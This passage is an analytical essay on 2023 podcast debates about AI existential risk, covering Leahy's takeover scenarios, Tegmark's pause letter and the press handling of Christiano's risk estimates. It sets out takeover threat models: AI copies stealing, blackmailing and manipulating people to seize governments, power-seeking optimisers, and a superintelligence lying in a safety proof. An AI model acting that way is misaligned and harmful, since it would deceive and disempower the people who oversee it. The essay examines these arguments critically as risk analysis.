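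When Leahy hedged, he usually did so after making a blunt statement. He said that if developers built unaligned agents "everyone instantly dies", and at once corrected this to "in short order". When Greenberg asked whether he meant sufficiently powerful systems, Leahy said yes, suggested six months, and then said he did not know how fast it would be but expected no more than a few years. He also softened his claim that researchers had "no idea" how neural networks worked to "basically no idea" when Greenberg questioned it. Christiano usually stated his uncertainty along with the claim. Because Leahy's qualifications tended to come later, a short clip of his interview could easily leave them out.

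### Refusing to give a scenario

Greenberg asked for one example of how a later version of AutoGPT might end the world. Leahy said he disliked giving concrete scenarios because they led to "futurist whack-a-mole". He would describe one possibility, and somebody would find a small detail that did not work and dismiss the whole risk.

He was right that this is bad reasoning. A detailed story is less likely than a vague one because every detail has to hold. If a story has ten independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all are true is only about 35%. But disaster could come in many ways. If there were ten independent routes to it, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 40%, and ruling out one route completely would lower that only to 37%.

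The same reasoning does not apply to a step that every route requires. If there is only a 10% chance that AI will have goals that conflict with human survival, the routes that depend on such goals have a combined probability of at most 10%, however many there are. On Bankless, Robin Hanson doubted several steps that Yudkowsky's scenario requires, so calling his objection whack-a-mole would not answer it. A speaker who never gives details also makes it harder for listeners to find the required steps, and a forecast without a specific event is difficult to prove wrong.

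Leahy illustrated a further reason with chess. He could not predict Magnus Carlsen's moves but could predict that Carlsen would beat him. Yudkowsky had made the same argument with the program Stockfish. The argument works in chess partly because the players start with equal pieces and Carlsen has a long record of winning. An AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity, and even Carlsen can lose to a decent player if he gives up enough pieces at the start. Leahy therefore needed to explain how an AI would get from a weak position to a strong one.

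Leahy asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, with no emotions or need for sleep, and with orders to make money. He said they might start by trading shares, then notice that it was easier to steal Bitcoin or blackmail their competitors. Greenberg said there was still a big gap between that and the end of the world. Leahy thought a thousand such minds could probably trigger a third world war without becoming any more capable, and he described two ways things could go further. The systems might improve their own software and quickly overwhelm people. Or they might take over the economy, replacing human workers and manipulating people with convincing fake identities until they controlled governments.

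Greenberg then made the argument easier to test by splitting it into three steps. Could a thousand von Neumanns make a billion dollars? Could they use it to create another hundred thousand? Could those build an army of drones? He found each step plausible, and Leahy liked this way of putting it. A sceptic can say which step seems doubtful, but the probabilities again have to be multiplied. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before, should give the whole sequence only about 51%.

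### The race and regulation on Bankless

Bankless released its interview with Leahy four days after the Greenberg episode. Hoffman conducted it without Adams. The chapters on AI companies' motives and the race between them take up about twenty-four minutes, and another eighteen go to regulation. Leahy was much more concerned with policy than Christiano was.

Hoffman summarised Leahy as saying that the main companies in the race all seemed to be motivated more by ideology than by money. Their motives affect what could stop them. A company that wants profit may slow down if customers leave or insurance becomes expensive, but people who believe they are building the most important technology in history may accept those losses and carry on, so stopping them may take a law.

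Leahy had complained to Greenberg about people in the field who said that incentives left them no choice. "You can just not do it", he said. He admitted that getting competitors to stop together was hard, but thought this was exactly what governments were for, since a small group was endangering everyone and could not agree among themselves to stop. Some of the people building AI had said publicly that it might wipe out humanity. He compared a company that continued despite believing there was a 10 or 20% chance of this to a drunk driver, and said "your keys should get taken away".

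That comparison is probably his best argument, because listeners need only believe what the companies' leaders say, even if they don't share his own view of the danger. It also works at the level of risk Christiano gave on Bankless in April.

The measures he proposed to Hoffman included a temporary limit on the computing power developers could use. Such regulation would buy time, but he did not present it as a solution to alignment.

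### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's technical plan for using that time was cognitive emulation, or CoEm. Leahy first described it as building systems as smart as humans and no smarter. Greenberg objected that even an old chess computer is better than people at chess, and Leahy agreed that a better description was a system that solves problems the way humans do.

A user who cannot read code cannot tell what is in a program GPT-4 has written. GPT-4 can explain the code, but its explanation may have nothing to do with how it produced the code, and it may give a different one if asked again. A CoEm system would record the reasoning that actually led to the result, and the user could open any step to see the evidence behind it. Leahy thought this was possible because human engineering already works this way. No single person understands every part of a laptop, but for each part there is someone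 who can explain it.

Greenberg doubted that science was so orderly, since scientists often follow hunches that they cannot explain and justify them only afterwards. Leahy largely agreed, and suggested that language models could supply the hunches while ordinary software handled the steps between them. But the record would then include the work of components that nobody understands, and checking it would depend on how small those components were. CoEm was still a proposal in 2023, and Leahy said he was not completely confident that it would work.

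Leahy did not claim that CoEm would solve alignment. If a user asked to be shot in the foot, he said, an aligned system would refuse and bring flowers, while a CoEm system would take off the whole leg. He said people could make such a system dangerous simply by running it in a loop, as AutoGPT did with GPT-4, and telling it to invent nanotechnology. So he wanted its owners to guard it like a state secret and use it to work out how to build an aligned system. He also begged researchers to stop publishing, although he had first become known for helping to release open models.

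CoEm could be safe only if governments or companies kept careless people from using it, which may explain why Leahy was spending much of his time with policymakers and journalists by June. He led Conjecture until 2026 and still emphasized legal limits that year, when he discussed on the podcast Modern CTO why the safest course might be to ban superintelligence outright.

### Against opponents

Leahy also took part in debates on Machine Learning Street Talk, a technical podcast. In *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argued that global control of AI was unrealistic and that regulation could not stop its progress. Leahy maintained that people had more control over the future than they might think. According to the show's summary, he said that regulation faced challenges but was worth exploring, which is much milder than what he told Greenberg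 the same week.

After the Bankless interview, Leahy debated George Hotz, a programmer famous for unlocking the iPhone. The host introduced Leahy with his claim that humanity was "super, super fucked", and Hotz began by agreeing. But Hotz feared that a government or a few companies would control superintelligence and treat everyone else the way a farmer treats chickens. He wanted developers to publish their systems so that everybody could have one.

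Leahy replied that nobody would get that far. Unless researchers solved the technical problem of control, superintelligent systems would deal with one another and ignore people, whether there was one of them or thousands. Hotz doubted that AI would want power at all, since humans had acquired that desire through evolution. Leahy again pointed to chess, where nobody tells a program to collect queens, but it usually prefers a queen to a pawn because a queen can do more. Hotz conceded that an optimiser would inevitably seek power, but still denied that it would get any if other systems were equally strong and opposed it.

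Both men now expected powerful AI to seek power. Their remaining disagreement was about whether many competing systems would keep each other in check and, if so, whether that would make people any safer. Leahy asked Hotz why his own AI would not manipulate him. Hotz said he could not stop it, and would treat it as a friend and hope for the best. Leahy said he disagreed but respected Hotz for following his position to its conclusion.

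Hotz also thought Leahy had set the limit on computing power far too low, and suggested preventing any one organisation from holding more than perhaps 20% of the world's supply. Leahy called this sensible if everyone had equally good software and defence was about as easy as attack, but he doubted both conditions. He said he could be badly wrong about the right level. When Hotz asked whether AI might suddenly leap ahead, Leahy said he didn't know but could not rule it out. He put the chance that GPT-4 was itself an existential danger at practically zero.

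With Hotz, Leahy was as blunt as ever about people who wanted humanity to die, but he conceded more than he had with Greenberg and attached more conditions to his claims. Hotz understood the technical arguments and had already accepted that intelligence was dangerous, so Leahy had less need to alarm him.

### The case for urgency

Leahy told Greenberg that there are only two times to react to an exponential, "too early or too late". For example, if a system's dangerous abilities double every six months, they are only one-sixteenth of the way to a critical level two years before they reach it. If a law takes two years to pass, legislators have to start then, while the problem still looks small. He cited Covid, which killed many people before governments reacted, even though experts had been warning of a pandemic for twenty years.

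His explanation of how societies make decisions also gave him a reason to speak plainly. Persuading one politician is not enough, he said, because the politician must also know that the public is worried, and the public must know that the politician knows. He wanted to be able to walk into any pub, mention AI and hear that the government should do something about it. That required shifting the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without being dismissed as extreme. Someone who believes the danger is close, and that governments will act only when concern is common, has good reason to state that concern in words anyone can repeat, because a list of conditional probabilities is unlikely to spread. Leahy pressed the point further in October in the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*.

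Leahy could be accused of overstating what he knew. Greenberg reminded him that people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. Leahy replied that anyone who judges a technology by the failures of past prophets will be right "until it actually matters", like a turkey that trusts the farmer until Thanksgiving. He thought people should look at the technology itself, and that since AI had been improving quickly, sceptics should explain why that improvement would stop. He forecast that each two-year period would bring at least as much progress as the one before.

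This is a fair answer to someone who refuses to look at the evidence. But the turkey story doesn't help us decide which warnings to believe, because someone giving a false warning could use it too. Asking sceptics why progress would stop also settles less than Leahy suggested, because a person can expect AI to keep improving quickly and still doubt that it will disempower people. Disempowerment depends on the systems' goals and on whether anyone can control them.

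Greenberg raised another common hope, that smaller disasters would come first and make governments act. Leahy said it was sociopathic to hope for people to die, which was unfair to anyone who expected such accidents without hoping for them. His better reply was to ask what signal people were waiting for. AI researchers had changed their definition of real AI each time a machine met it, and after a disaster somebody would still have to persuade governments to act.

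Hotz had another objection to delay. Leahy had argued that with all of humanity at stake, people should take a few years to understand what they were building, an argument he himself called boring. Hotz answered that this assumed the world was safe without more AI, when thousands of nuclear weapons were ready to fire. Leahy agreed that stopping development would not eliminate the risk. His case for waiting therefore depends on AI adding more danger than it removes. That is easier to defend than the claim that everyone will die by default, and it would be enough to justify the temporary limit he was asking for.

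Leahy sometimes made the situation sound hopeless, telling Greenberg that it was "already basically too late". Yet later in the interview he insisted that the future was undecided and that people could still coordinate and solve alignment. He told Greenberg's listeners to talk to their friends and send their representatives an angry email, whereas Yudkowsky had given Bankless listeners almost nothing to do.

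## Tegmark: the argument for a six-month pause

Leahy wanted the public to press politicians for limits on AI. Tegmark proposed a specific limit, a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and explained the reasons for it to Fridman.

### The letter

In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue and that people could keep using existing products. The request concerned only "a very small pool" of developers and had no legal force.

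Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside experts checking that developers followed them. Any system that met the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials, which is very hard to meet for software that nobody understands. Meanwhile, developers would help governments set up regulators, track large collections of computing power and make companies liable for harm. The institute published more detailed policy recommendations on 12 April.

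The signatories asked a series of questions, from whether machines should flood people with propaganda to whether humanity should risk losing control of civilisation, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such things. They gave no probability of disaster and did not describe how one might happen. They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

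More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that many of his friends had signed, and that many of them probably agreed on little else. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

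### From aliens to GPT-4

Fridman released the interview on 13 April, three weeks after the date on the letter. But according to a listener's *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, they recorded it only a few hours before the institute made the letter public. If so, Tegmark was anticipating objections and had not yet heard most of those his critics would make.

The two men talked for more than two and a half hours. According to the outline published by the Lex Fridman Podcast, they spent about twenty-five minutes on the letter and another forty on control and regulation. They discussed how AI might kill everyone only after more than two hours, whereas the Bankless hosts asked Christiano about it within ten minutes.

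According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a summary of the conversation, Fridman began by asking whether there was intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Tegmark guessed that no other life in the observable universe had reached a human level of technology, which would give people a great responsibility not to ruin their future. He added that people would probably meet an alien intelligence soon anyway, because they were building one. He said evolution had not shaped AI, so it need not fear death or care about its survival as animals do.

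Tegmark thought life could spread into space and flourish for billions of years, and a six-month delay would hardly matter to a future that long. But the same reasoning would justify a delay of sixty years, so it cannot explain why he asked for six months.

Tegmark called for a pause in 2023 because he had expected more time. Since the founding of his institute in 2014, AI had improved faster than he expected, while safety research and policy had moved more slowly. GPT-4 worried him partly because its design was so simple. When it works out the next word, information passes through the network in one direction, without the loops that let a brain go back over a thought. Researchers had also found that language models stored simple facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, very inefficiently. He thought that if such a crude design could reason this well, a few small improvements might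 produce another large jump in ability.

This is a good reason to worry, but it also exposes a weakness in the proposed pause. Tegmark asked companies to stop training more powerful systems, and outsiders could most easily check whether they had by watching for very large training runs. If small improvements in design could make a model much more capable, a company might surpass GPT-4 without a run large enough for anyone to notice.

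### Moloch

Tegmark described the heads of the companies as idealistic people who saw great promise in AI and had become trapped in a race, and he did not blame them. A chief executive who slowed down alone would lose ground to competitors, and the shareholders could appoint somebody else.

Tegmark called the trap Moloch. A guest on Clearer Thinking traced the name to a legend about people who sacrificed their children to a god to win wars. Fridman's notes for the episode link to "Meditations on Moloch", the 2014 essay that popularized the metaphor. Tegmark's examples included overfishing, where another crew can catch whatever fish one crew leaves, and the beauty filters that influencers use because their rivals do.

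He thought people had often beaten Moloch. Gossip discourages cheating in a small community because people avoid known cheats. Laws discourage it among strangers, and arms control treaties discourage it among states. He hoped the letter would put public pressure on all the companies at once, so that a chief executive who wanted to slow down could tell shareholders that competitors were stopping too.

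Whether pressure would be enough depends on what a company would do if its rivals stopped. If its leaders would gladly stop too, they only need confidence that the others will keep their word, which a public promise might give them. If they would see a chance to get ahead, someone has to enforce the agreement. Tegmark's praise for the leaders suggests that a promise might be enough, but his remarks about shareholders suggest that it would not, since investors could remove a leader who passed up a chance to get ahead. This risk is a strong reason for the moratorium that the signatories wanted governments to impose if the companies failed to agree.

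Sympathy for the leaders was also practical, because Tegmark needed their cooperation and people are more likely to accept a way out of a trap than an accusation of recklessness. Leahy took the opposite approach with his comparison to a drunk driver. The two men could still support the same law, because it would apply to trapped and reckless executives alike.

### Why six months, and what about China?

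Tegmark rejected the common objection that an American slowdown would let China overtake the United States. He said that China could not catch up in six months, which took the objection "off the table". He also thought the Chinese government was cautious because it too feared losing control of AI. It had already jailed a scientist for genetic experiments on humans that it considered too risky. He reminded Fridman that biologists had paused some genetic research in the 1970s, and thought AI developers could do the same despite the money at stake.

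Tegmark also rejected the idea that the AI competition was an arms race, which somebody can win. He called it a "suicide race", because everyone would lose if anyone's AI escaped control.

Someone who fully accepts this has little reason to care whether China catches up, and so no reason to prefer a six-month pause to a six-year one. Six months was a shrewd choice for persuading people who were not yet convinced, such as officials who saw AI mainly as a source of national power, but it made a longer pause harder to defend. Anyone who asked for a second six months would have to answer the China objection again, with a smaller American lead.

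### Profit as a single goal

Tegmark, who had studied economics in Stockholm, called capitalism an effective way of getting things done. But he thought it was going wrong in the same way a superintelligence might.

He explained this by describing a traveller who sets off in almost the right direction and never corrects course. The traveller gets closer to the destination at first, but eventually passes it and gets farther and farther away. If the destination is 100 kilometres away and the direction is wrong by ten degrees, the traveller is about 17 kilometres from it after travelling 98 kilometres. After 197 kilometres, the traveller is as far from it as at the start.

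On this account, profit is almost the right goal. Pursuing it made economies more efficient for a long time, then began to damage the environment. By then, some companies had become powerful enough to influence the regulators who were supposed to correct them. Tegmark expected an AI with one fixed goal to follow the same course with much greater ability. He said there was a mathematical proof that blindly pursuing one goal can eventually make things worse.

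The journey analogy is a good answer to anyone who thought AI must be safe because ChatGPT was useful, since a goal can do good for years before it does harm. But it assumes that nobody changes the traveller's course, and governments have often corrected companies, for example with laws against pollution and child labour. Tegmark agreed that correction was possible. He wanted rules that would apply to every company and still leave room for competition, and he wanted AI systems to keep asking people whether they were doing the right thing. Whether AI resembles an economy in the way he feared therefore depends on whether people could still correct it once it was more capable than they were.

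The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, complained that Tegmark "simply refuses to talk about capitalism" and talks about a demon, Moloch, instead. This is plainly wrong, since Tegmark compared capitalism with superintelligence at some length in the interview. Carrigan's complaint about the metaphor is more persuasive. He noticed that Tegmark sometimes used Moloch to mean competition between firms and sometimes spoke of it as a force with its own purposes. Blaming such a force makes it easy to forget that particular people own the companies, profit from the race and could leave it.

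### Losing power, and losing everything

Tegmark feared that people would lose much more than their jobs. Horses lost their place in the economy when engines could do their work, and he thought the same could happen to people, because the powerful have often mistreated groups they no longer needed. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. If people still controlled governments, they could tax the owners of the machines and live well without working. The danger he described is therefore greatest if a few people, or the machines themselves, also take political control.

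When he and Fridman discussed how AI might kill people, Tegmark pointed to the species that humans have driven to extinction, often just by destroying their habitats. His bluntest claim was that if people lost control, it was probable that "there won't be any humans". This was as stark as anything Leahy told Greenberg, but listeners who had come for the letter could easily miss it, because Tegmark said it late in a long conversation and called it his personal guess. Christiano was less pessimistic about survival. His estimates implied that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive.

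Tegmark agreed with Yudkowsky that there was a large chance humanity would not survive, and said this saddened him, especially as he had a young child. But he refused to call the situation hopeless. He thought people stop trying once they convince themselves that they cannot survive, and that those who solve seemingly impossible problems are usually optimists. He was also hopeful on The Lever's podcast, where he said that AI might cure disease and end poverty if developers took the right precautions.

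### What the time was for

Tegmark thought an aligned machine would have to understand human goals, adopt them, and keep them as it became more intelligent. He compared this with raising children, who for a few years are old enough to understand their parents' values and young enough to accept them. A machine that improves quickly might not stay at that stage for long.

Tegmark hoped that mathematical proof would eventually make AI trustworthy. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a short program can check a proof far too long for anyone to read. He wanted to reverse the approach of a virus checker, which looks for signs that a program is harmful, so that a computer would run an AI system only if it came with a proof that it was safe. AI could help by discovering useful knowledge, which researchers would then extract from the neural network and rewrite as a simpler program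 they could verify.

Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence could lie in its proof. Tegmark replied that the checker would be a piece of code, which nobody can persuade to accept a bad proof. That is a strong reply about the proof itself, but people would still have to specify exactly what the machine was supposed to prove. In 2023 nobody knew how to write a complete mathematical definition of safe behaviour for a system like GPT-4, and six months would not have been enough to find one.

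Tegmark thought developers could take other precautions immediately. They should not teach powerful AI to write code, connect it to the internet or let it learn how to manipulate people. He also worried about companies selling access to their models through an API, a connection that lets other programs use them. GPT-4 only answered questions, but anyone with access could use it to build an agent like AutoGPT. Companies had already done most of these things, and he hoped a pause would at least keep them from doing the same with stronger models.

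### The case for a specific demand

Tegmark's co-founder Jaan Tallinn explained why a specific demand was useful in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. He said people in the labs already had reasonable discussions about caution and coordination, and added, "But there's always one missing component: when." A company can agree for years that it should slow down at some point, but once somebody proposes a date, it has to accept or refuse. Tallinn also expected a pause to make companies look for more responsible ways of working, because it would show them that society considered their experiments reckless.

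The statement on extinction risk that followed in May contained no demands. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, said that if it were longer, "people might object to small details". According to the article, the lack of detail had helped to attract Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because it left their companies free to do as they liked. Their signatures were valuable evidence that the people building AI took the danger seriously, but signing required little of them, whereas someone who agreed to the pause in March would have had to change a company's plans.

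A demand also gives frightened listeners something to support, but people who reject the demand may reject the warning too. Someone who hears that AI could end humanity and that the answer is a six-month pause may reasonably suspect that the speaker is wrong about either the danger or the solution.

The institute's newsletter presented the letter in the same issue as a piece on an older precedent, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945 (Akhil, 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*). In both documents, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged the American government not to use it on Japan without first giving a warning or a chance to surrender. Like the letter, the documents made a specific request, but the government used the bomb anyway.

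### Objections and replies

Aaronson, then on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would decide that it was safe to resume. Yudkowsky objected that the letter did not go nearly far enough. The signatories had asked for "at least" six months, and Tegmark wanted the time mainly for companies to agree on safety rules and for regulators to catch up. Even that was ambitious, since the European Union had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and was still negotiating it two years later.

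Aaronson's question about when to resume was the harder one, because the signatories gave no test that would end the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from later in 2023, suggests instead that developers stop when tests find dangerous abilities in a model. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute later stopped relying on a fixed period. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely.

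Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Very few companies could train a system beyond GPT-4, and they needed large data centres to do it, which would have made a pause easier to enforce. But OpenAI had not revealed how much computing power it had used for GPT-4, so a competitor could not tell exactly where the limit was. Companies could also spend the six months buying chips and then train a larger model than they would otherwise have attempted. On the day Fridman released the interview, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI, the leading company, could therefore have joined the pause for a while without changing much, while its rivals caught up with GPT-4.

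Some supporters shared part of this concern. Mati, in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, thought a pause by only a few laboratories would probably have done harm, but still wanted humanity to get better at stopping a technology together when it needed to. The chance to practise this is a better defence of a short pause than any claim about what researchers could discover in six months. If companies and governments had managed to stop once and check that everyone had complied, they could have done it again when the danger was greater.

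Critics also objected that the letter lent credibility to hype. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four responded within days that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from harm companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Fortune repeated the complaint about diverted attention when it covered the May statement.

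The signatories had asked about propaganda and jobs before they mentioned loss of control, and several of their proposals, including watermarks and liability, would have helped with present harms. In October 2023 the institute joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in another letter, which proposed three American policies to deal with current and future harms together. This largely answers the charge of neglect. The charge of hype is harder to dismiss, because a warning that companies are building powerful digital minds can make their products sound impressive whatever the signatories intend. But the signatories asked those companies to stop, which makes advertising an unlikely motive.

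The companies did not agree to a joint pause. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that by September companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. Tegmark said that month that he had not expected the letter to stop developers, because competition was too intense, although many corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause. He now thought safety standards could lead to one. The Decoder quotes him as saying that agreement on such standards "will naturally cause the pause", since a company whose system fell short would have to wait until it met them. That is close to the responsible scaling policies that Christiano was defending by then, except that Tegmark's institute wanted outside experts, and not only the company, to judge whether a system was safe.

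## How hosts, the press and listeners reacted

Hosts, journalists and some listeners responded publicly to the three men's warnings, while the companies went on building more powerful systems. Much of this response is weak evidence of what anyone believed, because podcast hosts praise and thank almost every guest and need people to click on the episode. It is stronger evidence when a host changes his mind or asks listeners to act on what they have heard.

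### Bankless

Christiano spoke calmly in his interview and gave a range for the odds, but his host, David Hoffman, responded with alarm. In his newsletter on the day the episode reached subscribers, Hoffman wrote that odds of 10 to 20% were "low(ish)" but that the fate of the whole species was at stake. A few lines later he wrote "This is not a drill", and he urged readers to spread the word and make the problem a big deal.

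Hoffman's reasoning was sensible. People go out when there is a 10% chance of rain, but few would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. He needed only the probability to reach his conclusion, and a calm tone did not lower it.

But Christiano was only one cause of this alarm. Yudkowsky had frightened both hosts two months earlier, which also helps to explain why 10 to 20% could look low. Hoffman also wrote that Bankless had been discussing Moloch and coordination since it began, so the danger from AI fitted a worry he already had. His newsletter is good evidence that a hedged estimate can leave a listener alarmed, but it doesn't show that the estimate alone would have alarmed him.

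Hoffman cited Tegmark and told readers that Tegmark had called for a six-month pause on "all AI development". The letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This was probably an honest mistake, since Hoffman was on Tegmark's side and had no reason to make the proposal look extreme. It suggests that people can overlook the limits of a policy as easily as the conditions on a probability.

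The newsletter also promoted a sponsor and paid subscriptions. Hoffman warned that Christiano's answer "wasn't too optimistic", then ran a sponsor's message for a cryptocurrency course before telling readers what the answer was. The only action step he listed at the end was to become a paying subscriber and watch the interview.

Bankless promoted the same conversation as both comforting and frightening. Podcast apps listed it as "How to Solve AI Alignment", but Hoffman linked to the YouTube version as "How We Prevent the AI's from Killing us" in his notes to a later episode. Bankless (2023) also offered a digital collectible of the episode and promised in its description to "calm our fears on AI". The artwork came from the passage in which Christiano said that AI systems deployed everywhere would definitely kill people if they tried. This promotion shows what Bankless expected to attract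 an audience, but very little about what the hosts believed. The hosts also recorded a debrief on Christiano, linked from the episode notes, but they did this routinely, so it doesn't indicate unusual concern.

Hoffman had more reason to disagree with Leahy, his guest in June, because Leahy wanted government regulation and Hoffman had told readers in April that governments wanted to kill crypto. Hoffman nevertheless discussed regulation with him at length, spent about seven minutes comparing it with the regulation of crypto, and included a link to a website called Stop AGI. In his list of topics, Hoffman presented it as a fact that AI's power grows along two exponential curves, but he attributed the case for regulation to Leahy, writing "Why Connor thinks" it was the easiest way to buy time. This wording leaves open whether Hoffman agreed.

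### Patel, Greenberg and Fridman

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel introduced Christiano as the leading AI safety researcher and the person that "labs and governments turn to" for advice on their safety plans. Patel said this before Christiano had answered any questions, so it shows deference to his reputation and cannot show that hedging made him more credible.

Patel then pressed Christiano hard, though not as a sceptic. He asked whether legal limits on the use of AI would have to be worldwide. He also pointed out that alignment researchers hoped to read the minds of AI systems and modify them precisely, and said this level of control would be "beyond totalitarian" if applied to people. Christiano answered that it would be good to know whether an AI resented its work, since nobody should build one that did. Patel thought this was mainly an argument about avoiding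 a revolt. He asked Christiano to leave safety aside and consider how often past societies had found reasons to mistreat supposed infidels and traitors.

These questions make sense only to someone who expects AI to become extremely capable. Patel's persistence therefore shows that he took the subject seriously and did not simply defer to his guest, but not whether he accepted Christiano's estimate of the danger. He had recently interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman, who expected AI to bring something like a thousand years of intellectual progress within a month. Christiano said his own view was perhaps less extreme. As on Bankless, the host was comparing Christiano with someone whose views were more startling, which may be why Patel called Christiano's timelines modest.

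Spencer Greenberg's opinion is harder to tell because he presented most of his objections to Leahy as things other people say. When he spoke for himself, he usually objected to how strongly Leahy had put a point. In Clearer Thinking's transcript, for example, Leahy softens "no idea" to "basically no idea" after Greenberg suggests the first version might be "a bit of exaggeration".

But Leahy then gave a more useful answer. He said he could not explain why GPT had given a particular reply. He also said that OpenAI's engineers had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and that people on Twitter had got round their work in about two hours. He even guessed that the best physicists could solve the problem in ten years or so if they all switched to it. Greenberg's mild challenge had led Leahy to replace a slogan with claims that a listener could check. Greenberg did not comment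 on the retreat and moved on to the next objection, so Leahy does not seem to have lost much of Greenberg's goodwill.

Greenberg also volunteered his own worries. He thought a system like AutoGPT would sooner or later do something awful, for example if someone connected it to email. Late in the interview, Leahy insisted at length that people could still choose to stop, and Greenberg called this "an inspiring speech". He immediately asked, on behalf of a sceptic, how an AI that did bad things would get from there to killing everyone. The question is more informative than the polite compliment, because it shows that after more than an hour Greenberg still saw a gap in the case as a sceptic would hear it. He finished by asking what people without technical knowledge could do, but recommended nothing himself. Leahy urged them to act.

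Fridman treated Tegmark as a friend and thanked him warmly. Tegmark had been the podcast's first guest in 2018 and was making his third appearance, so Fridman had reasons for warmth unrelated to the proposed pause in AI development. Friendliness can still affect what an audience hears, and getAbstract's summary of the episode, *Max Tegmark*, presents host and guest together as experts calling for a pause. The summary has a rating of 9 and the label "Eye Opening", but getAbstract sells its summaries, so it is not a disinterested listener.

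### What the press did with Christiano's numbers

In early May, several news outlets reported on Christiano's Bankless interview. Their articles drew on the same remarks but gave readers very different impressions of the danger.

Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) gave the fullest account. Despite its headline, it begins with Christiano's lower figure and explains that the hosts had asked about a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario". It also includes his remark that if AI transforms the world within about a year, "a lot of things may feel like AI problems" because they happen so soon afterwards. This helps explain the higher figure, since his 50-50 covered disasters of that kind as well as a takeover.

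Without that remark, the two figures seem to contradict each other or reflect a change of mind. Bove, Al-Sibai and TechRadar's writer all left it out. TechRadar's writer had apparently read the remark, since the article credits Business Insider for the story.

| Article | Figure it leads with | The writer's own words for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | 50% | "a risk to humanity" |
| Gulf Insider | 50% | "a decent chance" of AI destroying humanity |
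| TechRadar | 50% | "a relatively small chance" of mass death |
| Al-Sibai, in Futurism | 20% | "AI Apocalypse" |
| Bove, in Fortune | 10 to 20% | "a very decent chance" of calamity |

The second row comes from Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site. Gulf Insider's *Former OpenAI Researcher Says There's a 50% Chance AI Ends in 'Catastrophe'* is a reprint of the Decrypt article, so the headline could reach people who don't read Decrypt. The first quotation under the headline is the one about a 10 to 20% chance of takeover, so anyone who read that far would have seen two different numbers almost at once.

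The journalists' adjectives varied even more than their figures. TechRadar's writer thought a chance of up to 20% was relatively small, while Bove described the danger as both "non-zero" and "very decent" in the same article. This is a good argument for Christiano's habit of giving numbers, since every writer quoted the figures and readers who distrusted the adjectives could look at those instead.

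The press was less careful with Christiano's qualifications. He had introduced the lower estimate with "I think", "maybe" and "something like", but no headline included any of these words. Al-Sibai used only the top of the range. Bove's quotation omits "something like", which the other articles include. Bove also wrote that the calamity could come "in the near future", although Christiano had tied his 50-50 estimate to the arrival of human-level AI, not to a date.

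Al-Sibai also changed Christiano's meaning by writing of AI passing a threshold of "human sentience". Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, and Christiano was talking about systems with human-level abilities. Al-Sibai kept Christiano's expectation of a transition lasting about a year, but presented it as his view of how "our end by AI" would come, as if that end were certain. TechRadar's opening describes Christiano as someone involved in creating ChatGPT. ChatGPT did depend on RLHF, but he had left OpenAI more than a year before its release.

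Unlike the other accounts, Bove's included dissenting views. The computer scientist Perry Metzger thought that AI capable of revolting was years or decades away, and that its makers would probably have time to steer it. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Meta, called it "utterly impossible" for AI to develop uncontrollable abilities overnight. Both men had been commenting on other warnings, and LeCun's objection hardly applies to Christiano, who had told Bankless that he did not expect AI to kill everyone out of the blue.

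TechRadar's writer was not especially alarmed. After a few jokes about films, the writer discussed violations of privacy and the threat to jobs, which they considered the most pressing danger. A large number in an opening line therefore shows mainly that the journalist thought it would get readers' attention. It doesn't prove that the journalist believed the number, and it is even weaker evidence that readers did.

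None of these accounts used the fuller list of estimates Christiano had already posted. Business Insider asked him for comment outside working hours and received no immediate reply.

Journalists also criticize warnings that lack figures. After the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could end humanity, Fortune (2026) ran a piece complaining that he gave no proof or specific examples and was more likely to create anxiety than change.

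### What listeners left behind

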